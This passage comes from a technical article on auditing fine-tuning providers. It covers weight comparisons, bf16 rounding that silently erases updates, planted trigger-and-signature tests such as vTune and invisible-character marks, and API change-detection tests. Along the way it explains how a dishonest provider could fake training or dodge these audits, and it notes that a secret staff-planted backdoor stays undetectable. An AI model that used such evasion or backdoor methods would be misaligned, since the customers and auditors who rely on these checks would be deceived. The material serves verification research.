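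Five adapters were enough to recover the base weights of an image classifier and of the image generator Stable Diffusion. For the language model Mistral-7B, Horwitz and colleagues used 12 adapters from instruction training and 8 from preference training. In the instruction-training case, the typical mean squared error fell from about 10⁻⁸·⁷ for a single fine-tuned model to about 10⁻¹⁶·⁵ for the recovered base.

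A group of customers could use the result as the "before" file and subtract it from each of their models. But the method recovers whatever the models have in common, so if the provider made the same hidden change to every customer's model, that change would become part of the recovered base. The method also works only on models with merged low-rank adapters. Horwitz and colleagues leave full fine-tuning as an open and probably harder problem.

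Two customers can learn something without reconstructing anything. If both have merged adapters on the same base, subtracting one model from the other cancels the base:

W′₁ − W′₂ = M₁ − M₂

If two models add rank-16 adapters to the same base model, the difference between their weights should have rank 32 or less. If the provider used different base models, the difference normally has full rank. Horwitz and colleagues tested this by mixing a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with models based on version 1.5, and the 1.4 model stood out. If two customers supplied different data but the difference is exactly zero, the provider probably trained neither model or gave both customers the same one.

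### Weights that changed without training

Even if the base model is trustworthy and the changes follow the right pattern, the model may not have learned anything. The easiest way to fake that pattern is to add random noise to the tensors that training should have changed.

Plain noise is often easy to recognise by its stable rank, which for a square matrix of random numbers is about a quarter of the maximum rank, or 1,024 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Altaf's thirteen released updates were more concentrated, with stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. A careful cheat can get past this test by giving the noise the same singular values as a genuine update but random singular vectors. Altaf built such an update for Qwen3-0.6B to see how it would affect the model.

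| Model | Accuracy on school maths problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% |
| Base model with plain noise, two attempts | 4.1% and 4.8% |
| Base model with noise that copied the real singular values | 5.8% |
| Base model with the real update | 64.5% |

In each case the change was as large as the developers' real update, so relative displacement could not distinguish it from that update. The noise ruined the model, which a customer would notice at once. Weaker noise might do little harm and still make every entry differ from the base, but Altaf does not report testing it. In the Llama3-V case, MiniCPM's developers said the disputed model might be a copy of theirs with noise added.

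#### Reordering the hidden units

It is also possible to change nearly every weight in a layer without changing what the model does. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, and the output is a weighted sum of the two:

f(x) = 2 × max(0, 3x) + 5 × max(0, −x)

The order of the two units does not matter, so someone can swap them along with their output weights. Someone can also double a unit's input weight and halve its output weight.

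| Version | Input weights | Output weights | f(1) | f(−2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, −1 | 2, 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Units swapped | −1, 3 | 5, 2 | 6 | 10 |
| First unit rescaled | 6, −1 | 1, 5 | 6 | 10 |

After the swap, the input weights differ by (−4, 4), a relative displacement of 179%, and the output weights differ by (3, −3), a relative displacement of 79%. All four weights have changed, but the outputs are the same for every x.

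The same trick works in large language models. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write a common kind of layer as

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux))

where G, U and D are weight matrices, σ is a fixed function applied to each entry, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Reordering the rows of G and U and the columns of D in the same way leaves the output unchanged. *SELF* (2025) reports a reordering throughout a whole model that greatly changed its attention weights but altered its raw output scores by only about 0.00008.

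Reordering a matrix's rows would make every measure in the earlier table misleading, and two related models could then have a low cosine similarity. A verifier can often undo the reordering. Zhu and colleagues compare each row of one matrix with each row of the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If the verifier restores the original order and subtracts again, the difference for a reordered copy is zero.

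Another approach is to compare quantities that don't depend on the order or scale of the units. In the small network, multiplying each input weight by its output weight and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + (−1) × 5 = 1, and the other two versions also give 1. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) uses this principle to build a fingerprint from the singular values of products of weight matrices. Such fingerprints can show that two models are related, but not how much training separates them. Zhu and colleagues describe other output-preserving changes that defeat an earlier test based on matrix products, but their own test, which matches the units' activations, still detects that the models are related.

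### What a weight difference settles

If the trainer committed to a base model in advance and delivers a file in the same number format, comparing the two sets of weights settles both the change claim and the isolation claim. The isolation claim is true for the delivered file if every frozen tensor exactly matches its starting values, whatever the trainer's motives. The change claim is true if the intended tensors differ from their starting values, but noise or reordering can also cause such a difference.

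A weight difference can disprove the provenance claim, for example by showing that the base model is wrong or that the rank is too high for the stated adapter, but it cannot confirm the claim. In one experiment, Altaf trained a model on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. Altaf then trained a control model on the same pairs after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. On about 190 new pairs, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the control did so 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

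The two weight differences had the same size and nearly equal stable ranks. The strongest directions of the first model's update had an overlap of 0.27 with the control's and 0.28 with those of a second run on the real preferences, on a scale where 1 means identical. A verifier with both checkpoints could not have used these measures to tell which model had learned the preferences, whereas a test of 190 questions showed a clear difference. Altaf tested this on only one small model, which had learned the preferences only modestly.

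## When updates are too small for the number format

A weight can be registered with the optimizer, receive a gradient at every step, and still end the run with exactly its starting value. This happens when every update is smaller than the gap between neighbouring values in the number format. A verifier who subtracts two checkpoints and finds mostly zeros can't immediately tell whether the training failed, the saved file doesn't show the changes, or the training method normally changes few weights.

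### How bf16 rounding removes an update

A bf16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The exponent selects a range between two powers of two, and the fraction divides that range into 128 equal steps. Larger numbers therefore have wider gaps between them.

| Size of the weight | Gap to the next value | Update needed to move it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00098 to 0.00195 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 |
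| 0.00195 to 0.0039 | 0.000015 | 0.0000076 |
| 0.0156 to 0.031 | 0.000122 | 0.000061 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |

The last column is half the gap because programs normally round to the nearest value. For example, bf16 stores a weight of 0.02 as 0.02002, and the neighbouring values are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.000122, away. If the optimizer subtracts 0.000005, the exact result is about 0.020015, which rounds back to 0.02002. Each later step starts from the same number, so a thousand such updates leave the weight unchanged when they should lower it by 0.005, a quarter of its value.

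An update of 0.000005 can change only weights smaller than about 0.002. If a matrix's entries follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, and every update is exactly 0.000005, about 92% of the entries would stay unchanged. With a standard deviation of 0.01, 85% would. The 0.02 assumption gives realistic weight sizes. Their median would be 0.0135, and Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured medians of 0.0098 to 0.0177 in five language models.

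### Unchanged entries and unchanged tensors

Amazon's Plumbline system caught this fault in a real training setup, where AdamW was updating bf16 weights in place with a learning rate of 0.000005. Wen and colleagues sampled weights that a step should have changed and found that 92% had not changed, though the loss looked normal. The close match with the calculation is partly luck, because the share depends on the model's weights and on Adam's actual step sizes. But the calculation shows that rounding alone could produce a figure this high.

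The fault can make a model much worse. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned robot-control models and checked the updates every 100 steps. When the optimizer updated bf16 weights directly, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates at every check. In seven comparisons, every run that kept a 32-bit copy of the weights beat every run that did not, and in five the gap exceeded Singh's threshold of 10 points.

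Santillana reports that 21% of VectraYX's trainable tensors had not changed at all after 300 steps with bf16 weights. This figure counts a tensor as unchanged only if none of its entries changed. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix in which 92% of the entries did not change still has more than 300,000 that did, so it counts as changed. Comparing Santillana's 21% with Plumbline's 92% therefore can't show which run lost more of its training.

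Tensors that don't change at all are likely to be small ones with large values. Normalization scales are likely examples because they usually start at 1, where an update of 0.000005 is hundreds of times too small to register. In many language models, two of the nine tensors in each layer are normalization scales, but they hold fewer than one in a thousand of the layer's weights. A count of unchanged tensors can therefore look alarming even when those tensors hold few of the model's weights.

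Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights greatly reduces the number of unchanged tensors. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of robot control, 11.9% to 13.3% of trainable tensors were identical at the start and end of a 40-iteration window when the program updated bf16 weights in place. With a 32-bit copy, the share was 1.4%.

### Three ways to keep small updates

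The usual remedy is to keep 32-bit master weights. The optimizer adds its updates to these, and the program makes a bf16 copy for the forward and backward passes. In the example above, the master weight falls by 0.000005 at each step. After 13 steps it has passed the halfway point to the next bf16 value, so the copy changes too. The master weights take extra memory, 28 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

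A trainer can easily believe that a run has master weights when it has none. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) describes a common setup in which the programmer loads the model in bf16 and then turns on the training program's bf16 option. The option appears to request mixed precision, but the optimizer receives bf16 parameters and updates them directly. Singh checks for this by printing the number format of every trainable parameter. If the parameters are in bf16 and the optimizer keeps no 32-bit copy of its own (PyTorch's AdamW doesn't), small updates will be rounded away.

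Stochastic rounding needs no extra copy. The program rounds up or down at random, with a probability that depends on how close the exact result is to each neighbouring value the format can store. An update of 0.000005 to a weight of 0.02 has about a 4% chance of moving it to the next value, 0.000122 away. Over 100 steps the weight makes about four jumps, for a total of roughly 0.0005, which is the intended change plus some noise.

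The third remedy, compensated summation, stores the amount lost to rounding in a second number and adds it back at the next step. After 13 updates, the stored remainder is large enough to change the weight. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses a version called error feedback when copying weights from 32-bit numbers to bf16. Error feedback takes 6.9 gigabytes of extra memory for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

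Stochastic rounding can also complicate the isolation claim. A frozen weight that is already a bf16 value stays the same when rounded. But if the base model is stored in 32-bit numbers, rounding the same frozen weight to bf16 twice can give different results. A verifier should then check that each frozen weight is one of the two bf16 values on either side of the original.

### What saving and merging can still remove

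Master weights protect the updates during training, but many trainers deliver a bf16 file. Saving that file rounds the total change once. If a weight of 0.02 drifted by 0.00005 over the whole run, the file contains its starting value. The trainer can still recover the change if they kept the master weights.

The 32-bit weights and their bf16 copy can behave very differently. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The trainer usually keeps 32-bit master weights, while a bf16 copy generates the answers. Gao and Gao trained Qwen3-1.7B this way at a learning rate of 0.000001 and found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the copy's weights changed at each step. In one test, one step raised a 32-bit copy's accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84%, but the bf16 copy was still at 19% after three steps. A verifier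 who judged the training by the bf16 copy's answers after one step would have concluded that it did nothing.

A more precise copy of a model's weights can perform worse. Gao and Gao saved the master weights of one run in several formats and tested each on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. The bf16 version solved 58.5%. The version in fp16, a 16-bit format with gaps eight times narrower in the normal range, solved only 16.5%. It included small changes that the bf16 copy had rounded away, so training had never tested their effect on the answers. This was an extreme case. Of nine runs with ordinary rounding, five had a gap of at least 12 points at some checkpoint, and two had one at the end. Using stochastic rounding for the copy, and calculating the loss with that same copy, kept the two versions within 3 points of each other. The experiments cover models of up to 4 billion parameters,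 and many of the experiments used a single run per setting. Still, they are a good reason to test the exact file that users will run.

#### Merging a small adapter

Gao and Gao expect adapters kept in a separate file from the base weights to avoid most of this loss. This is because B starts at zero, where the gaps between bf16 values are tiny, so it can store very small numbers. Adapters also usually train at higher learning rates.

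Merging brings the problem back, because each entry of the adapter's update is added to a much larger base weight and the sum is rounded. The barely trained VectraYX adapter had an average relative displacement of 0.13%. For a matrix whose entries are about 0.02 in size, that is a typical change of 0.000026, less than half the 0.000061 needed to change a weight of 0.02. If the weights and changes are independent and normally distributed, merging such an adapter into bf16 would leave about 70% of the entries unchanged. At a displacement of 1%, about 18% would stay unchanged.

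The share of unchanged entries overstates how much of the update is lost. Each entry that changes moves by at least a full gap, which is often more than the adapter specified, and this partly makes up for the entries that stay the same. Under the same assumptions, about 60% of the weaker adapter's intended change would survive on average. A trainer can avoid the loss by delivering the adapter separately or saving the merged model in 32-bit numbers.

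### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning typically uses very low learning rates, and the resulting weight differences contain many zeros. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after such training, including methods such as DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In every model in their main comparison, at least 68.5% of the weights were unchanged, although the developers had trained all the parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for about 8,000 steps, kept 86.0% of its starting weights. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

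These figures depend on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. The gap between bf16 values is smaller than this for weights below about 0.002, so the tolerance hides changes in the weights that move most easily. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, the share of unchanged weights fell from 80.8% to 52.5% in a maths model trained with the PPO algorithm, and from 96.0% to 71.8% in Eurus-7b-kto. It barely changed in DeepSeekMath 7B, going from 68.5% to 68.1%.

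*The Path Not Taken*, by a separate team (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a relative tolerance of 0.1%, which for bf16 amounts to requiring identical values. Its example is a pair of weights, 0.000001 and 0.000002. The second is twice the first and about 134 gaps away, but a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 treats them as equal.

| Source | Models | Interval | Counted as unchanged | Share unchanged |
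|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Ten, from 7 billion parameters up | Whole stage | Within 0.00001 | 68.5% to 96.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Twelve, 1.5 to 30 billion | Whole stage | Identical in bf16 | 36% to 92% |
| *What a Weight Update Buys* | Several, 7 to 8 billion | Whole stage | Identical in bf16 | 26% to 79% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | Five, 0.5 to 7 billion | One step | Identical in bf16 | About 99% |

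Unlike the other rows, the last row measures changes per step. A weight that is unchanged in 99% of steps can still change over a run of several hundred steps, so an auditor who compares the first and last checkpoints should not expect to find 99% of weights unchanged.

#### The training data or the number format?

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the unchanged weights mainly to the data. In reinforcement learning, a model often trains on text that it wrote or would be likely to generate, so it needs little adjustment. As evidence, they report that supervised training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a selection of its own answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Removing a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point made almost no difference.

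Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the sparsity to rounding. They found that about 99% of parameters received a non-zero gradient at each step, so the unchanged weights had not been left out of training. At their learning rate of 0.000003, about 95% to 98% of the weights in their five models were too large for a typical update to register in bf16. *AuroraRL* (2026) found that only 1.27% of the weights that one step changed in 32-bit numbers also changed in bf16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found few unchanged weights in 32-bit numbers, more in fp16, more still in bf16, and the most in an 8-bit format.

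Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning favours certain regions of a model and that bf16 hides the smaller changes elsewhere. Raising the learning rate made most of the sparsity disappear, as the rounding explanation predicts. However, their training software keeps its running totals in 32-bit numbers, so small updates in a consistent direction should eventually add up to a visible change. In five runs from the same base model with different data and methods, the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. Rotating or reordering a layer's weights, without changing what the model computes, reduced the overlap in that layer to chance.

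That test doesn't fully separate the explanations. Small weights change most easily in bf16, so five runs from the same base would tend to change the same small weights even if training favoured no region. Rotating or reordering a layer changes which positions hold the small weights, so it would remove the overlap in this case too.

The two explanations are compatible, because rounding sets how far a weight must move before its stored value changes, while the data and method determine how far it moves. In one model that Zhu and colleagues examined, more than a third of the weights were unchanged after over 3,000 training steps. At a learning rate of 0.000001, that many steps in one direction would move a weight by about 0.003, far more than it takes to change the stored value of a weight of 0.02. If that run used a similar rate and kept master weights, many of its updates must have been very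 small or have cancelled out.

Sparse changes can also affect the rank test for merged adapters. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weight differences had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so an auditor would be unlikely to mistake these models for merged adapters. But rounding can raise the rank of a small update, so their result does not show that the updates had full rank before rounding.

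### Reading the zeros in an audit

The size of the unchanged weights helps show whether rounding is the cause. For a weight of 0.0001, the nearest values the format can store are only 0.0000005 away, so an update of 0.000005 moves it by about ten gaps. If even the smallest weights in a large matrix have not changed, rounding is an unlikely explanation, and the update was probably never applied to the matrix or never saved to the file. If the small weights changed and the large ones did not, rounding is the likely cause.

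An auditor can also look for a cut-off in size above which weights hardly ever change. When an optimizer updates bf16 weights in place, this cut-off is about 256 to 512 times the learning rate, however long the run. At a learning rate of 0.000005, it lies between about 0.0013 and 0.0026. The cut-off may be blurred because Adam's steps are sometimes larger than the learning rate. With higher-precision master weights, larger weights can also change if their updates keep the same direction for long enough.

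| What the auditor finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A whole matrix unchanged, including its smallest weights | The matrix was frozen, missed its updates or was not saved |
| Almost no changes above a cut-off set by the learning rate | The optimizer updated bf16 weights in place and lost most of the training |
| Many zeros in the bf16 file, few in the 32-bit master weights | Saving in bf16 hid the changes |
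| Many zeros after reinforcement learning, with some large weights changed | Normal for this kind of training |

Normalization scales have no small entries to examine, so the auditor can ask for the optimizer's saved state instead. If Adam's running estimate for a scale is above zero, the scale received a gradient even though its value did not change.

These checks work best when the trainer is honest. A dishonest trainer could change a small share of the weights, mostly small ones, and describe the run as reinforcement learning. The large number of unchanged weights would then look normal. The trainer could also fabricate the optimizer state or claim to have deleted the 32-bit weights.

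## Testing the model's behaviour without its weights

A customer of a closed fine-tuning service can only query the model and cannot compare its weights with the base model's. The provider gives the customer a model name to use in each request, but the model that responds could be the fine-tuned one, the unchanged base model or, as Jin and colleagues note, a cheaper model trained to imitate the fine-tuned one.

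Asking the base model and the fine-tuned model the same questions is a weak test. Language models usually choose each token at random from several likely ones, so even a single model gives different answers to the same question, and light fine-tuning may barely change the answers. Customers get clearer evidence by planting something in the training data that no other model would have learned, then testing for it.

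### Planting a secret response

Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *vTune*, plant pairs of phrases. The method has five steps:

1. The customer shows a sample of the dataset to a strong language model, which writes a prompt for generating text on the same subject.
2. A second model uses this prompt to write a trigger and a signature. It keeps adding to the signature until the phrase is too unlikely for anyone to guess.
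3. The customer copies a few examples from the dataset, adds the trigger to the end of each question and puts the signature at the start of each answer.
4. The customer mixes these copies into the dataset and sends everything to the provider.
5. When the model is ready, the customer sends it some of the triggered questions and counts how many answers begin with the signature.

In one maths dataset, the trigger mentioned a textbook exercise and the signature was a fragment about people who prefer chocolate to strawberry. The trained model produced the fragment and then solved the problem. In most experiments, the planted examples made up about 0.5% of the data, or 50 in a dataset of 10,000.

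#### Calculating the p-value

The p-value is the chance of getting at least this many signatures from a model that never trained on the data. Let q be the chance that such a model gives the signature in one answer. For at least m signatures in N answers, the binomial formula is

p = Σₖ₌ₘᴺ C(N, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of N. Zhang and colleagues require a signature in at least 10% of the answers. Suppose the customer sends 50 triggered questions, so that five signatures are enough, and q is 1 in 1,000, which is far higher than in practice. The first term is

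C(50, 5) × 0.001⁵ × 0.999⁴⁵ ≈ 0.000000002

and the remaining terms add almost nothing, so p is about two in a billion.

This calculation treats the 50 answers as independent, but they all share one signature. Zhang and colleagues consider a cheat who guesses the most likely signature and gives it every time. If the guess is right, all 50 answers match, so the cheat's real chance of passing is q, or 1 in 1,000. The customer should therefore make q tiny rather than ask more questions.

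The published p-values range from about 10⁻³³ to 10⁻⁴⁵. They may already be the chance of a single correct guess, because Zhang and colleagues call them "modal p-values" and give the same figures for later runs on much smaller datasets. To estimate q, they generated 1,600 signatures per dataset and took the highest probability among them. The sample could have missed a more likely signature, so the estimate may be too low. But the untrained models' probability of giving the signature was too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, so a lucky guess is not the main worry.

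#### Results on open and closed models

Zhang and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on Gemma 2B and two sizes of Llama 2, using seven datasets that included recipes, medical questions and computer code. They report how often the signature appeared for Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on each dataset. In 11 of these 14 combinations of model and dataset, it appeared in 88% to 100% of the answers to triggered questions. The lowest rate was 36%, for Llama 2 7B on summaries of Japanese news, and this was still easily enough to pass. The signature never appeared in answers to 100 ordinary prompts.

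The planted examples had little effect on the quality of the models' work. Llama did worse on the Japanese summaries with the planted examples than without them, but Gemma did better, so the difference may be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service with GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 1,500 examples from each of two datasets. The signature appeared in every answer to a triggered question. They conclude that OpenAI performs the service as stated, but this goes further than the evidence because, as they acknowledge elsewhere, the test can't show how many passes over the data the provider made, or whether it trained all the weights or only an adapter. The test is cheap, though. A workshop version of *vTune* gives a typical cost of $1 to $3 and at most ten queries for the check.

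### Passing the test without doing the work

A provider might save money by training on only part of the data. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with 50 planted examples among 10,000 and a pass mark of 50%, the provider would need to train on about 51% of the data for an even chance of passing. The calculation assumes that a model gives the signature only for planted examples it trained on. Since all 50 share the same trigger and signature, a model that learned the pair from a few examples would probably give the signature for the rest too.

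In vTune's tests with Gemma and the recipes, five planted examples were enough for the model to produce the signature every time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A provider who trained on a random tenth of the data in the first scenario would have a 57% chance of including at least five planted examples. vTune would therefore often miss the provider in Jin and colleagues' example, who uses half the data and makes one pass instead of three.

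Another way to cheat is to find the planted examples and train only on those. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for them, and it succeeded only when the planted examples made up 10 of 100 maths examples. Newer models may do better. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of a dataset a provider would have to include before reaching a planted example, if it started with the examples that contain the most common phrases.

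| Dataset | Three-word phrases | Five-word phrases | Ten-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 100% | 53.5% | 0.5% |
| Questions about Wikipedia passages | 100% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Maths | 99.9% | 68.4% | 20.7% |
| Code | 100% | 100% | 31.6% |
| Medical questions | 99.8% | 99.8% | 49.0% |

Zhang and colleagues consider this attack unreliable because the provider does not know how long the planted phrases are. But a provider could start with ten-word phrases, and in two of the five datasets that would have led almost straight to a planted example. A customer could make the search harder by using several pairs of phrases. This would also make the answers more like independent trials, although each pair would probably need about five examples of its own.

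Zhang and colleagues don't report testing an attack that needs no training. The customer's test questions are copied from the training file, so a provider could keep the file, look up each question and return the stored answer, including the signature, without knowing which examples the customer had planted. The customer can prevent this by adding the trigger to new questions. The provider could then put similar training examples in the base model's prompt, and the model might copy the pattern.

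*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes three levels of dishonest provider: one that ignores the possibility of a test, one that recognises known test prompts and sends them to the genuine model, and one that imitates the genuine model's answers. A secret trigger helps against a provider that looks for published prompts, but not against one that consults the training file for every question.

### Invisible marks in the training documents

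Some customers can't add odd phrases to their data, for example because it consists of news articles or poems. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) hide the planted pair in invisible characters. The method is mainly for authors who suspect someone has trained on their work without permission, but a fine-tuning customer could use it too.

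Each mark has eight groups of four invisible characters. The first five groups form a cue, and the last three form a reply. The owner inserts the cue between the words of one part of a document and the reply between the words of the next part, repeating both many times. To test a model, the owner sends it text that contains the cue but not the reply, and checks whether the model's continuation contains the reply.

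The owner starts with K random marks, uses one and keeps the rest. To check whether a result could be chance, the owner later tests all K marks in the same documents and ranks them by how often the model gives the matching reply. If the model never trained on the marked documents, the mark in use is no more likely to rank first than any other, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/K, or 1% with 99 unused marks. Unlike vTune's p-value, this limit does not depend on an estimate of how likely an untrained model is to produce the reply. A vTune customer could do the same by generating 100 pairs of phrases and planting only one.

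Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on sets of 1,000 documents, with the mark in 40 to 60 of them. They detected 29 of 30 marks, and no unused mark produced its reply in more than 100,000 attempts. They missed one mark that was in 40 of the news articles Mistral trained on, because the model never gave the reply. An owner relying on this test alone would have concluded that the model had not trained on the articles.

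Small amounts of marked text often have no visible effect. With 30 marked news articles, Mistral gave the reply in 4% of attempts, compared with 30% for 40 articles and 77% for 50. A provider can also remove the marks by deleting invisible characters before training. Li and colleagues tested only adapters and don't claim that the method works for every kind of full fine-tuning.

### Comparing two interfaces

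A customer who planted nothing can still test whether two interfaces serve the same model. Researchers developed these tests to catch changes that should not have happened, such as a provider switching to a cheaper model. A fine-tuning customer would instead compare the fine-tuned model with the provider's public base model, hoping to find a difference. A false alarm would then make the customer believe that training took place when it didn't, and a missed difference would make an honest provider look dishonest.

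*Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a standard statistical approach, collecting answers from both interfaces and testing whether they come from the same distribution. One version checks whether two answers from different interfaces match, token by token, less often than two from the same interface. This version needs long answers and can miss small changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that for smaller models this version detected a quantized substitute less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is the false alarm rate the test allows.

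#### Using token probabilities

Some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the logarithms of these probabilities. They do this ten times for each model, because the numbers vary slightly from one request to the next, and calculate

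S = average over tokens of |mean log probability in model 1 − mean log probability in model 2|

To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, they pool the 20 results, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and count how often the random groups differ by at least as much.

The test distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an average AUC of 0.915 on small changes to five open models, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing on the same changes. Tracking token probabilities could detect full fine-tuning after a single step, but only 23% of the interfaces the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned those probabilities.

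Adapters were much harder to detect. In a small Qwen model, 256 adapter steps moved the weights by 0.000014, about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the adapter's low rank. The learning rate of 0.000001 probably contributed, since Santillana judged a rate five times higher to be far too low for the VectraYX adapter. A customer's adapter, trained at a normal rate, should be easier to detect.

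#### Prompts on a knife edge

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from text alone. Their method, B3IT, looks for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. A model gives every token a score, and if two scores differ by d, the ratio of their probabilities is

e^(d/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.0001, two tied tokens each appear half the time. If training raises one of the scores by just 0.001, the ratio becomes e¹⁰, and that token appears about 22,000 times as often as the other. For an ordinary prompt, where the top token leads by 1, the same change reduces the lead to 0.999 and the model still gives the same answer every time.

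A customer who compares ordinary answers at temperature zero may see no difference between two models with different weights. With B3IT, the customer would look for tied prompts on the base model and send them to the fine-tuned one. Chauvin and colleagues found such prompts on 78% of 131 commercial interfaces. After one step of fine-tuning, the test still had an AUC of 0.87.

#### Testing for a different model

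Two tests from October 2026 are meant to detect larger substitutions. In one, described in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the team uses a chi-squared test to compare how often each option appears with how often it appears in stored answers from a trusted interface. They tried the test on every pairing of 16 models.

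In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to detect a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. They run the claimed model themselves, measure how unlikely each answer is under it, and count the answers that are still very unlikely after adjusting for the provider's temperature. This requires the claimed model's weights, so it would suit a customer who has the fine-tuned weights and pays someone else to host them.

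| Test | Answers needed for one check | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 10 from each model, one token each | AUC of 0.915 on small changes |
| B3IT | 15, one token each, plus 50 stored answers per prompt | AUC of 0.90 on small changes |
| Picking from a list | 250, plus 1,000 stored answers per question | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four claimed models |
| API-TAIL | 200 | In 13 of 16 settings, caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time; false alarms at most 6.9% |

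The 99.5% figure gives little information about false alarms. For each claimed model, Miao and colleagues averaged over 15 substitutes and one honest case, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would lower the score by only 0.3 percentage points. They also compared different models, not a base model with a lightly fine-tuned version of itself. Mei and colleagues had trouble detecting substitutions between closely related models. In one setting, their test almost never detected the previous release of the same model, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests.

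#### Differences that have nothing to do with weights

One interface openly adds its own instructions to every request. Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79% of checks on short answers and 99% of checks on longer ones, although nothing suggested that it served another model. A dishonest fine-tuning provider could exploit this by adding a paragraph of instructions to the base model instead of training it. A comparison with the plain base model would then find a clear difference.

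Changes in hardware or software can have the same effect. The team that tracks token probabilities monitored 189 commercial interfaces for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. It asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed what had happened. In a separate trial of B3IT, Together AI's records confirmed one of eight changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one.

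Both tests take few resources, so a customer can keep using them after delivery. *KBF* (2026) classes them as methods that compare an interface with its past behaviour. A customer who has found a planted signature could repeat such a test every day to check that the provider has not quietly gone back to the base model.

### From behaviour back to parameters

If a secret signature appears in answers to new questions, the customer's data has almost certainly influenced the system, whether through training, a prompt or a stored file. Even if the influence came through training, the signature doesn't show which tensors changed. VectraYX accidentally trained its whole language model when it planned to train only an adapter. This could have taught the model a signature just as well, so the customer would not have noticed that supposedly frozen weights had changed.

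A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. The provider may have done nothing, the planted examples may have been too few, or the learning rate may have been too low. The adapter may also have trained properly but never been loaded, as happened to the saved adapter in the SOFT code. Scores on ordinary tasks don't resolve the ambiguity either, since VectraYX's test result stayed the same after Santillana raised the learning rate.

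Testing more prompts gives a customer evidence only about the kinds of prompts tested. Suppose a customer sends 300 randomly chosen prompts to both models at temperature zero and the models' answers match every time. If the answers differed on 1% of such prompts, the chance of missing every difference would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The customer can therefore be fairly confident that the models rarely differ on prompts of this kind. Jin and colleagues point out that a customer cannot detect a backdoor planted by the provider's staff as long as its trigger stays secret.

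To narrow down the reasons for a missing signature, the customer can order a second, very small job in which every example contains the trigger and signature. If the signature appears, the provider can train and load a model, and the fault probably lies in the first job's data, settings or execution. However, a dishonest provider could do the small job properly and still skip the expensive one, so the customer would need evidence about the original run itself. If the signature is still missing, the customer has good reason to ask for the training log and the result of a one-step test, which an honest provider can use to find the fault.

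## Repeating part of the training

A provider that did only a sixth of the agreed work could still deliver a model with the right weights changed and a customer's secret signature in its answers. A verifier who has the code and data can check whether the weights came from the agreed data and procedure by repeating the training and comparing the results. But repeating everything takes as much computation as the original run, and the results often don't match exactly, because the effects of small differences in hardware and software build up over thousands of steps. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed repeating only short segments, each starting from a checkpoint that the trainer saved during the run.

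### The stored history and the distance test

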